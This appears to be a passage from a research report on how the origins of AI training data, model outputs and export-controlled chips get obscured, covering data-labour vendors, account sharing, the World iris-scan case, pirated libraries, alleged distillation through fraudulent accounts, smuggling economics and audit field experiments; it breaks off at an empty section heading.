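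Amazon replied to SOMO by pointing to its standards for suppliers, which require safe conditions and ethical behaviour. Appen said it had introduced new rates to ensure that all contributors earned at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said it had invested in improving its contributors' experience, and objected that its poor score from Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms on working conditions, was too subjective. It did not confirm that it worked for Amazon. These replies mostly concern the treatment of workers, which was SOMO's main subject, and would not help anyone trace a dataset.

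Workers can fill some gaps in a map made from company documents, because they know which firm pays them and which office they go to, even if the client never mentions that firm in public. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) presents what it calls the first comprehensive map of Africa's content moderation industry, made with the workers' participation.

### Appen's military contracts

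Appen has also sold language data to the US military. Reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism saw contracts worth $17 million, awarded between 2005 and 2020 (Pulitzer Center, *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military*, 2026). About $145,000 was for work connected with the Rivet Joint, a surveillance aircraft that intercepts communications. A secretive Air Force unit called Big Safari installs the aircraft's systems. Two other contracts mentioned Somali, one for a database of telephone conversations with transcriptions and the other for Air Force research on speech technology.

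The reporters also interviewed people who had done Somali-language work for Appen. Ismail (not his real name), who left Somalia as a child, transcribed recordings between 2015 and 2018, at first from Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. The recordings included news reports and public meetings. He and his friends used to ask each other what the work was for. The platform hid even the project manager's name.

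Ismail's transcripts may have gone to the military, but the investigation does not establish this. The contracts show that Appen sold Somali data to military agencies, and the interviews show that Somali speakers worked without knowing who the client was. The record that would connect a particular task to a contract is inside Appen, which did not respond to the reporters. Nine former managers told them that the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. One, who had managed Somali teams, often did not know why a client wanted the data. The fullest response to freedom of information requests to the US military was 720 pages with every word blacked out.

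Naming the client when the work began might not have been enough either. Appen built a catalogue of speech and text datasets that it could sell to different buyers. A vendor could truthfully tell a worker that a recording was for a voice assistant, then later sell the same recording to a military agency. To keep workers informed, the vendor would have to keep a record of each sale and be able to contact them again.

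As early as 2019, The Intercept warned that gig workers might unknowingly label data for military AI, in an article on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had a contract. In March 2024, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that workers on a Russian gig platform had unwittingly trained facial recognition tools used to detain activists in Moscow. *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry* (Pulitzer Center, 2024) later identified the platform as Toloka and the client as a company called NTechLab. In one task, workers had to identify what people walking past a camera were doing. The forums where workers discuss such tasks were a useful source for the reporters, and the client could also have read them.

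### Who is using the worker's account?

Clients on a crowdwork platform see each worker as an account, which may show an identification number, a country, the languages the person speaks and a score for past accuracy. These details belong to whoever registered the account, who may have rented or sold it to somebody else.

Workers have good reasons to buy or rent someone else's account. Some platforms or projects are closed to people in certain countries, and pay can depend on where the worker appears to live. Silva cites Fairwork's finding that workers in poorer countries have substantially worse conditions even when they do the same tasks for the same client and perform as well or better. A skilled annotator in Nairobi can therefore gain by appearing to be in Texas. The account's owner collects rent, and the vendor still gets labels to deliver to its client.

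If the task is to draw boxes around cars, the labels may be good whoever drew them. Misidentified workers are a problem when a dataset's value depends on who made it, such as when a buyer has paid for the judgements of American nurses or for recordings of people from one region of Kenya. A dataset description that repeats the account profiles will then be wrong, even if its author was honest. The consent form can also be worthless, because the person who agreed to the terms is not the person who was recorded.

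Shared accounts can also distort measures of quality. Labelling projects often give the same item to several workers and treat agreement as evidence that the label is correct. When three accounts label a comment as a threat, their agreement gives the label some independent support if they belong to three people. But if one person operates all three, the client has paid three times for one opinion, and the high rate of agreement makes the data look better than it is.

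The platform is the most likely to notice that someone other than the owner is using an account, because it can see devices, login locations and payment details that are hidden from a client who receives only the finished labels. A sudden change of country, or ten accounts paid into one wallet, is worth asking about. An identity check at registration doesn't help, because the real owner passes it before handing over the password. Even a later video check can fail if the owner agrees to take the call.

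Some data workers have to assume a false identity as part of the job. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan annotator whose second job was being the human behind supposedly AI sex chatbots. An algorithm told him which persona to adopt. Anyone who collected those chats as conversations between people and machines would have mislabelled both the speaker and the kind of data.

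### World's iris scans in Kenya

Knowing who supplied the data does not establish consent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Kenyan workers said Appen asked them to supply photographs of children for a few cents each. A photograph does not show whether the worker who supplied it is the child's parent.

The iris-scanning project World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's head Sam Altman co-founded, led to a much fuller examination of consent. It aims to distinguish humans from bots, not to sell training data, but it collected biometric data much as a dataset builder might. People in Kenya went to sites such as a conference centre in Nairobi, where a device called the Orb scanned their irises. They received cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings, or $45, in return, as Kanali reported in *Kenya orders WorldCoin to delete biometric data* (2025). That is, at the low end,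 about ten times the video annotators' daily pay. Over 300,000 Kenyans gave iris and facial data, according to Techpoint Africa.

World could presumably show that people had walked up to the Orb and accepted its terms. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group, argued that this consent was invalid because World had induced it with cryptocurrency. It also argued that World had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, which Kenyan law requires before such collection begins. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court agreed.

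The Katiba Institute lists her three orders. The first prohibited World from collecting or processing more biometric data in Kenya without an adequate assessment, or with consent induced by cryptocurrency. The second quashed the decision to collect the existing data. The third required World to permanently delete that data within seven days, under the Data Protection Commissioner's supervision.

A regulator could have noticed that the impact assessment was missing before the first scan by asking for it. The people scanned were less likely to object, as few would know that the law required one. The applicants had not been scanned themselves. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the commissioner's complaints process was open only to people whose own data was at stake, so the court let the applicants sue in the public interest. Without that decision, the case would have had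 to wait until someone who had taken the $45 complained.

It is unclear whether anyone verified the deletion. The Katiba Institute later welcomed it and praised the commissioner for ensuring "full compliance" with the orders, which is reasonably good evidence that the commissioner was satisfied. Katiba had opposed World, and the commissioner is listed as a respondent in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), so Katiba had no obvious reason to flatter either. But Katiba did not explain in its statement what the commissioner's staff inspected or how they looked for other copies.

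Confirming that no copy of the data remained would have been difficult. The case involved companies in the United States, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, among others, and the complaint covered the transfer of data as well as its collection. An official in Nairobi can watch an engineer delete a folder, but to check for other copies the official would need logs showing where the data had been sent, access to backups in other countries, and a way to find the identification codes made from the iris images. Otherwise the official has to rely on World having listed every copy. The public evidence supports the claim that World deleted data under supervision, but it can't rule out a surviving copy.

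### Pirated libraries

The origin of a pirated book or paper is usually easy to see. Library Genesis, a "shadow library" that distributes free copies without the right to do so, lists titles and authors in its catalogue. Its operators are anonymous and out of reach. In 2024 a federal court in New York ordered them to pay publishers $30 million after they failed to appear.

A developer may download books from a pirate site directly or get the same books from someone else. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site, circulated for years as part of a large public dataset called the Pile. Someone who downloaded the Pile didn't have to visit a pirate site, though reading the description of Books3 would have given them reason to ask where the books came from.

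The best evidence about who used these libraries comes from lawsuits against developers, which courts can reach. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Library Genesis and other sources. He ruled that training on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library out of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The plaintiffs learned what Anthropic had downloaded because a court could compel it to hand over internal records, which is much simpler than trying to find a book inside a finished model.

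### Model outputs obtained through false accounts

A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had distilled Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the laboratories allegedly bought it through proxy services, intermediaries that resell access from large pools of accounts.

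The false record here is the account registration. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Only a company that can compare many accounts would notice that they share payment methods or send nearly identical requests at coordinated times. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

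Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including one by Alibaba of over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the February total for all three laboratories. The report also says that some proxy services secretly save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell the transcripts. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, allegedly trained on transcripts that it had bought from data vendors. Even a genuine invoice for every transcript would not have shown that the people in the conversations had agreed.

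Moonshot allegedly went further and passed its own customers' requests to Claude, then returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. Forwarding them exposed customers' private material, including login credentials, to a company the customers did not know was involved. The practice also corrupts later records, because a customer who saved the answers as a dataset could credit them to Kimi in good faith and have no way of discovering the mistake from the dataset.

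Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It can count exchanges much more reliably than a reporter can because it has the raw logs, but outsiders have not seen them. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports. US agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

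None of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. China's Commerce Ministry has rejected the US officials' accusations as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted in February that the line between fraud and ordinary industry practice is also disputed. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is hard to describe as ordinary practice, but it is less settled whether a developer may train on another company's outputs that it obtained openly.

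### Why nobody can give a rate

Workers can reliably report that they had no contract, what they were paid, or that their instructions left out the purpose of the task, but they usually can't say where the data went. Contracts and leaked files can show that a sale took place, but seldom whose work it included. The Appen investigation had both kinds of evidence but could not link them.

Measuring how often origin is lost would require a list of all datasets or labelling projects and a fair sample from it. Reporters instead find workers through associations, online forums and personal contacts. Workers who fear losing their jobs or take their non-disclosure agreements seriously are less likely to talk, and those with no complaint have less reason to. Journalists have investigated Toloka and, separately, its subsidiary Mindrift. The reporters on the second investigation concluded that the opacity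 was "by design", as GIJN records, but the first investigation had given them grounds to look there. A vendor that no reporter has examined may be just as secretive, so the two investigations don't show that Toloka is unusual.

Reliance on public records also skews the evidence. Appen's military work came to light partly because American defence contracts are publicly recorded. A sale to a private arms company, or to a government that publishes nothing, would be much harder to find. Anthropic's figures count the exchanges it detected on its own service, but do not show what share of any laboratory's training data they made up.

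A vendor could estimate fairly cheaply how often its registered account owners do the work themselves. It would let an outsider pick a few hundred accounts at random, contact the owners using details the vendor did not choose, and ask whether they had done the work.

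## Theory: when false records pay and when a check deters them

Most people who falsify records of origin do it for money, so economics can help predict when they will. The usual starting point is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which argues that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it, on average, than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. In this theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose, and they don't have to calculate perfectly.

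### The deterrence condition

For someone who cares only about average profit, cheating pays when

G > p × L

where G is the extra gain from cheating instead of dealing honestly, p is the chance of being caught and punished, and L is the loss that follows. L includes fines, prison, confiscated goods and future business that the cheater would otherwise have had.

Deterrence also depends somewhat on attitudes to risk. Becker's full expression for the value of an offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the money equivalent of the punishment and U is the satisfaction the person gets from a given sum. If a government raises p and cuts f by the same percentage, the average penalty stays roughly the same, but the change deters people who like risk and encourages people who dislike it. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies that found the chance of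 conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the sentence. In the model, this means those offenders liked risk. Chip smugglers may be different, and the arithmetic below assumes they are indifferent to risk.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that distributors in China were selling racks of Nvidia's B200 chips for about $489,000, roughly 50% above the American price, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. That implies an American price of about $326,000, so G was about $163,000 per rack before the costs of freight, brokers and forged papers.

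Suppose the authorities seize some of the racks in transit and do nothing else. Each seizure costs the smuggler a $489,000 sale, so the smuggler breaks even when the authorities seize one rack in three. If they seize one in four, the smuggler still makes about $41,000 on each rack bought.

Usually, though, investigators discover a scheme after the goods have arrived, so deterrence depends on the punishment. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken to China, assumes that 25% of diversion comes to light, with a range from 10% to 80%. This is an informed guess, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every detected smuggler were punished, deterrence at a 25% detection rate would require a loss of more than $652,000 per rack, or twice what the rack cost. A prison sentence could easily be worse than that for a smuggler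 living in the United States.

But Epoch AI counts discoveries by journalists as well as by the authorities, while Becker's p is the chance of conviction. If local prosecutors convict only one in ten of the smugglers discovered, p falls to 2.5% and the loss needed to deter smuggling rises to $6.5 million per rack, or $652 million for a hundred racks. A shell company can't pay that, and its owners can abandon the company. If the conduct is legal where the smuggler lives, the local p is zero and heavier local penalties make no difference.

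| Chance of punishment | Loss needed to deter, per rack, at the July 2025 mark-up | Loss needed to deter, per server, at November 2026 quotes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $204,000 | $3.1 million |
| 25% | $652,000 | $9.8 million |
| 10% | $1.6 million | $24.5 million |
| 2.5% | $6.5 million | $98 million |
| 0 | No loss is enough | No loss is enough |

The right-hand column uses prices from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, which puts a server with eight of the newer B300 chips at about $550,000 in the United States and about $3 million in China. At those prices, a smuggler could lose four out of five servers and still make a small profit.

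Enforcement is partly responsible for the higher gain from smuggling. By mid-2026 a B300 server cost about $1.1 million in China, up from $589,000, and Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, attributes the rise partly to the American crackdown on smuggling routes. When the government closes a route, supply shrinks, the price goes up and the remaining routes become more profitable. The crackdown has still had some effect, since a Chinese buyer now gets far fewer servers for the same money. A Shenzhen trader named Wu said that restrictions raise the price but demand becomes very low beyond a certain point, according to The Insider's *WP*, which summarises a Washington Post report.

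The November figures are asking prices, and some of the sellers may have nothing to sell. Caijing's *倒卖B300* follows a broker who spent about two months looking for B300 servers in Shenzhen without closing a deal. One evening the broker joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying, and all of them turned out to be brokers. The people along the chain also have to share any real mark-up, so none of them necessarily earns the whole $2.45 million.

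Members of a scheme also face different losses. Someone who signs a false export filing in California risks prison in the United States, whereas selling the server in Shenzhen is legal under Chinese law. Sensible organizers therefore have whoever has the least to lose make the false statement, and that is often a new company abroad. An established reseller has years of future orders at stake, which a supplier can cut off without going to court or extraditing anyone. That threat is weak against a new firm created for one purchase.

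### Why auditors drift

A check raises p only if the checker reports what it finds. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a chain of three parties: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who can get it, and an agent whose work the supervisor examines. In one example, an engineer tests a sample of a worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. If the engineer gets a fixed wage from the owner and nothing from the worker, the engineer has no reason to lie.

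The result changes once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The owner wants to pay less for faulty work, so the worker and the engineer both gain by hiding the faults and sharing the pay the worker would otherwise lose. In the extreme case where the owner can observe nothing else about quality, Tirole finds an engineer in this supervising role "completely useless", and the owner would do better not to hire one.

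Cash is a risky way to reward a supervisor because it leaves evidence. Tirole's examples are mostly favours, such as the jobs that defence contractors gave to officials they had dealt with. These bargains are easy to keep because the agent knows what the supervisor saw and can tell at once whether the report was favourable. The principal may need years to notice a pattern. Trust between supervisor and agent also grows over time, so Tirole recommends short relationships and outside auditors, though he concedes that someone must then monitor the auditors.

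When the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, the fee itself rewards a false report, so no secret payment is needed. An auditor might earn $20,000 a year from a data-centre operator and expect to keep the work for five more years. Reporting missing servers would then cost the auditor $100,000 in fees. If a false report has a 2% chance of exposure, the auditor would have to lose more than $5 million when exposed for honest reporting to be more profitable.

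Reports can get worse even if nobody makes this calculation. Some auditors ask to see the lease and switch on the machines, while others accept photographs. If firms keep renewing the lenient auditors' contracts and drop the strict ones, the lenient auditors will have most of the work within a few years, even if none of them knowingly lies.

The standard reply is that auditors need a good reputation, since a certificate from a firm that passes everyone is worthless to anyone who wants the truth. But a server maker that profits from the order, or a developer buying a cheap dataset, may mainly want a document for its files. Tirole's model assumes that the principal always wants the truth, so it is somewhat optimistic when applied to trade in chips and data.

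If the principal later observes something related to the truth, Tirole's solution is to tie the supervisor's pay to that observation. A back-check, meaning a second, independent measurement of a sample that the auditor has already reported on, provides such an observation. It exposes invented findings better than it exposes laziness. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking. An auditor who never opened the boxes can pass off a wrong count as an honest mistake, so the penalty has to depend on the error, whatever the excuse.

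### Why it is cheap not to know

An American server maker is liable for a reseller's diversion only if it had "knowledge". For the maker, p is therefore the chance that someone can prove it knew, and every intermediary lowers that chance.

Suppose a maker sells to 200 resellers, each of which has a 5% chance of diverting its order. If the resellers act independently, the chance that at least one diverts is above 99.99%. The maker can be practically certain that some of its servers will reach forbidden users, yet no single sale comes near the "high probability" that counts as knowledge. Asking more questions might raise the figure for one reseller from 5% to 60%, and then the maker would have to refuse a profitable order or risk prosecution. The maker is therefore safer not asking, as long as no red flag appears and it does not self-blind.

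Sellers on the Chinese side use intermediaries in much the same way. Server owners can't easily tell a real customer from a rival or someone who will report them, so they deal through brokers. Caijing says each additional broker isolates a layer of risk. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, describes a seller who does not know where his goods come from. An investigator who questioned him would learn little about their origin, even if he answered truthfully.

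Buyers of training data have even less reason to ask, because a buyer who asks about consent may learn that it has to throw the data away.

One remedy is to hold the first seller responsible for where the goods end up, whatever it knew. In Tirole's terms, the seller would then have reason to "put the screws" on its resellers, because it would be penalized for their lies. But honest sellers would also be penalized for frauds they couldn't have detected. They would probably respond by refusing small or unfamiliar customers, most of whom are harmless. A middle course is to require specific checks on large orders, such as asking the landlord to confirm the lease, and to punish sellers that skip them.

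### What a sample can find

Suppose an inspector picks n items at random from the list of what a site should hold. A share f of the items is missing, with replicas in their place, and the inspector's test has a chance s of exposing any replica it meets. A single pick reveals the fraud with probability f × s. All n picks miss it with probability (1 − fs)^n, so the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − fs)^n

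With a quarter of the items missing (f = 0.25), the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the test exposes a replica (s) | Detection with 20 items | Detection with 200 items | Items needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 99.4% | 119 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 39% | 1,197 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

A larger sample can make up for a weak test, but not for one that every replica passes. Dummies will all pass a serial number check if someone has moved the stickers from real machines onto them, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. An inspector with one afternoon would then learn more by switching on 11 machines than by reading a thousand labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirming with a cryptographic reply from a running chip.

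The middle rows of the table also overstate the detection rate in one common situation. The formula assumes that each replica is an independent chance to notice something wrong. Suppose instead that one inspector in ten knows what a replica looks like, and the other nine would accept any number of them. The average s is still 0.1, but the detection rate is about 10% with either 20 items or 2,000. Better training would help, as would sending a different inspector next time.

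Detection also depends on f. If 1% of the items are missing, even a perfect test on 20 items finds the fraud only 18% of the time, and 95% detection takes 299 items. Good audits should therefore push diverters towards taking a few servers from each of many sites. The host can also make f zero among the racks the inspector sees by choosing which ones to show. Random selection requires a list, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. They add that an inspector without a record may still notice that a building is much too small.

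The same arithmetic applies to consent forms. Reading a form has an s close to zero, since a forged signature looks much like a real one. Phoning the person named on the form is a far better test, unless the vendor provided the phone number.

### When several checks are better than one

If three checks each miss half of all frauds and fail independently, only one fraud in eight gets past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%), which makes layered verification attractive. Avellar and Grunewald, who recommend layered verification for chips, argue that each check imposes some cost on a cheater and that these costs compound.

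The multiplication fails when the checks rely on the same source. Suppose a seller asks a customer for a lease, an auditor reviews the seller's file, and an official compares the file with the customer's declared line of business. All three may be reading the same forged lease. If the seller accepts it, the others probably will too, so three checks catch little more than one. If there is a 40% chance that everyone who relies on the forgery accepts it, at least 40% of frauds will get through, however many more people read the file.

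Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their proposed checks rely to some degree on documents or materials from the exporter or the chip's owner, who could falsify them. Their argument about compounding costs is therefore strongest when the combined checks use evidence from different sources, since a forged lease, for example, does not change how long a chip takes to answer a distant server or how much electricity a building uses.

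Verification methods that work differently can still share a weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares physical inspection with chips that report their own location. Each of these chips relies on a secret internal key, and anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. That would not fool an inspector in the building. But both methods start from a list of existing chips, so both would miss a chip that left the supply chain before anyone listed it.

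Nuclear inspectors made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because it at first relied on inspecting particular facilities. More visits to the same facilities would not have helped much. The agency later began using a wider range of information about each country.

People who take part in a fraud are a source of evidence that its organisers can't easily control. If each of 20 participants has a 5% chance of talking, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks is 64%. That chance is lower if the participants are relatives or all fear the same employer. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. A check that forces a diverter to hire people to build and label replicas may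 therefore be useful even if the replicas pass.

### Predictions for audits, registries and end-use checks

The theory predicts that who chooses and pays the auditor matters more than how detailed the audit form is. Reports should become more truthful when someone other than the audited firm assigns the auditor, pays from a common fund and ties part of the pay to back-checks. Raising the fee while the audited firm still controls it should do little, and could make matters worse, because the auditor then has more to lose by offending the firm. This part of the theory is wrong if auditors hired by the audited firm are as accurate as those assigned at random.

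A registry will probably catch contradictions but miss a lie that is repeated consistently. It should therefore work best when the manufacturer makes the first entry and people with their own reasons to be accurate, such as lenders or insurers, make later ones. If the holder writes every entry, the registry will mostly just organize the holder's own claims.

End-use checks should find more when officials arrive without notice, choose which machines to inspect and switch them on. A high pass rate from announced visits is weak evidence of compliance unless someone has measured how often the same visit would detect a planted fake. Where local courts won't punish diversion, a failed check should deter it mainly if the supplier or licensing authority then withholds the next shipment. Checks should also deter less as prices rise, because a diverter making $2.45 million on a server can afford working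 replicas to show inspectors, while one making $163,000 on a rack may not bother.

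## Field experiments: which changes make auditors report truthfully

Polluting factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, provided the best test so far of whether auditors report more truthfully when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays them. Four economists and the local regulator changed the auditing rules for half the factories and kept the old rules for the rest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

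### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

On paper the scheme was strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. The board also punished polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the plants studied. But it lacked believable information. Its staff assumed the figures in the audit reports were wrong, so they gave the reports only a cursory review.

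Prices suggested that they were right. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants that hired their own auditors reported paying 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants under the new rules, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

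The researchers also arranged back-checks, in which staff from engineering colleges visited plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spot, typically about ten days later. The colleges did not compete with these auditors for work, because they audited a different class of plant.

In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the normal spread of that pollutant's readings. They then averaged the results into a single score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

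Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect anyone to check them. These auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for suspended particles such as soot and dust, but the colleges found 59% over it. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. The audits misdescribed clean plants as well as dirty ones because an auditor who has taken no measurements can't tell them apart, and a figure just under the limit attracts little attention.

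| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Reported compliance minus measured compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms volunteering. Under the new rules, though, auditors still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

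About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, so truthful reports changed behaviour mainly where severe punishment was likely. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

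The emissions result is less certain than the result on false reports. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

### Which of the four changes worked

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central pay, back-checks and bonuses, because all four applied to every plant under the new rules. Testing each change alone would have needed many more plants.

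The evidence on the bonuses, which began a year after the other changes, is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the bonuses started. This is consistent with auditors taking more care once accuracy affected their pay, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the jump. Back-checks may also have improved accuracy without the other changes. Auditors at plants under the old rules reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their clients, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

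The researchers think the changes depended on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can take the money and still invent readings. Back-checks do little if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. This argument is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it, so an agency that adopts only one or two of the changes can't count on the 80% reduction.

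More visits are not an adequate substitute. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports a second experiment in Gujarat that increased visits by the board's own inspectors. Plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be visited and cited. But the inspectors were no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and average emissions did not fall significantly.

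### Announced audits of Indonesian roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether the certainty of an audit deters fraud, using auditors who already worked for the government. It studied 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a road with public money, typically around $8,800. Before construction, officials told a random group of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly examine their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%.

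To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. Some material is always lost during construction, so Olken built four short test roads to find out how much.

In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audited villages. Most estimates of the effect are around eight percentage points, though one version of the analysis gives only 4.8, which could be due to chance. Officials had exaggerated quantities rather than prices, probably because the price of gravel is easy to look up, while few people would dig up a road to check how much was used.

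The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the threat of an audit was enough to reduce theft. Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly faulty ledgers, missing receipts or improper tenders, which rarely prove a crime, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. Where the village head faced an election within two years, the estimated loss fell to about 6%, which suggests that audits deter more when the person responsible has something to lose.

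Olken also invited hundreds of ordinary villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials. A worker has a personal reason to notice unpaid wages, whereas the whole village shares the loss from a thin layer of gravel. By analogy, data workers may be good at exposing a vendor's false claims about their pay but less useful for checking whether the vendor had a licence for the images.

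One kind of favouritism increased under the audits. Project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not examine.

### Smugglers who changed route in the Philippines

A customs reform in the Philippines shows how much this kind of substitution can matter. The government hired private firms to inspect imports before they left their countries of origin, to stop importers from understating their value and paying too little duty. Between late 1989 and early 1992, it required these inspections only for imports from nine Asian countries or territories, and it exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers responded by splitting large shipments or declaring low values. The government lowered the threshold to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November.

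In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) compared imports from the nine places with imports from elsewhere. Importers used the small-shipment trick less but sent more goods through export processing zones, where they owed no duty. This shift amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the nine places. The data are consistent with no change in total duty avoidance, although the reform would have looked successful to anyone who checked only small shipments.

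Yang models when it is profitable for an importer to switch routes. The importer owes duties of T and can smuggle a share s of its goods. Its profit from a route is Ts − cs² − F, where F is the cost of setting up the route and c determines how fast bribes and risks grow with s. Profit is highest when s = T/(2c), where it equals T²/(4c) − F.

Suppose tighter inspection has raised c to $200,000 on the old route, which has no set-up cost. On another route, c is $100,000 and setting up costs $20,000. An importer that owes $100,000 makes $12,500 on the old route and would make only $5,000 on the new one, so it stays. An importer that owes $200,000 makes $50,000 on the old route but $80,000 on the new one, so it switches and smuggles everything, rather than the half it would have smuggled on the old route. Yang's data fit this pattern, since displacement was greater for goods with higher tariffs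 and larger volumes.

### Automatic pollution monitors in China

Another approach is to remove the person who reports. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu studied China's switch to automatic air-pollution monitoring. They made 654 comparisons of readings just before and after the switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of fine dust and soot, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The air can't have become that much dirtier on the days monitoring changed, so officials had been underreporting pollution. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air had underreported more.

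This is strong evidence that automation can correct false reports, but the Chinese state wanted the data and controlled the monitors. By contrast, a chip that reports its own location sits in a building that the suspect controls, and the suspect may have years to tamper with it.

### Accredited auditors for AI chips

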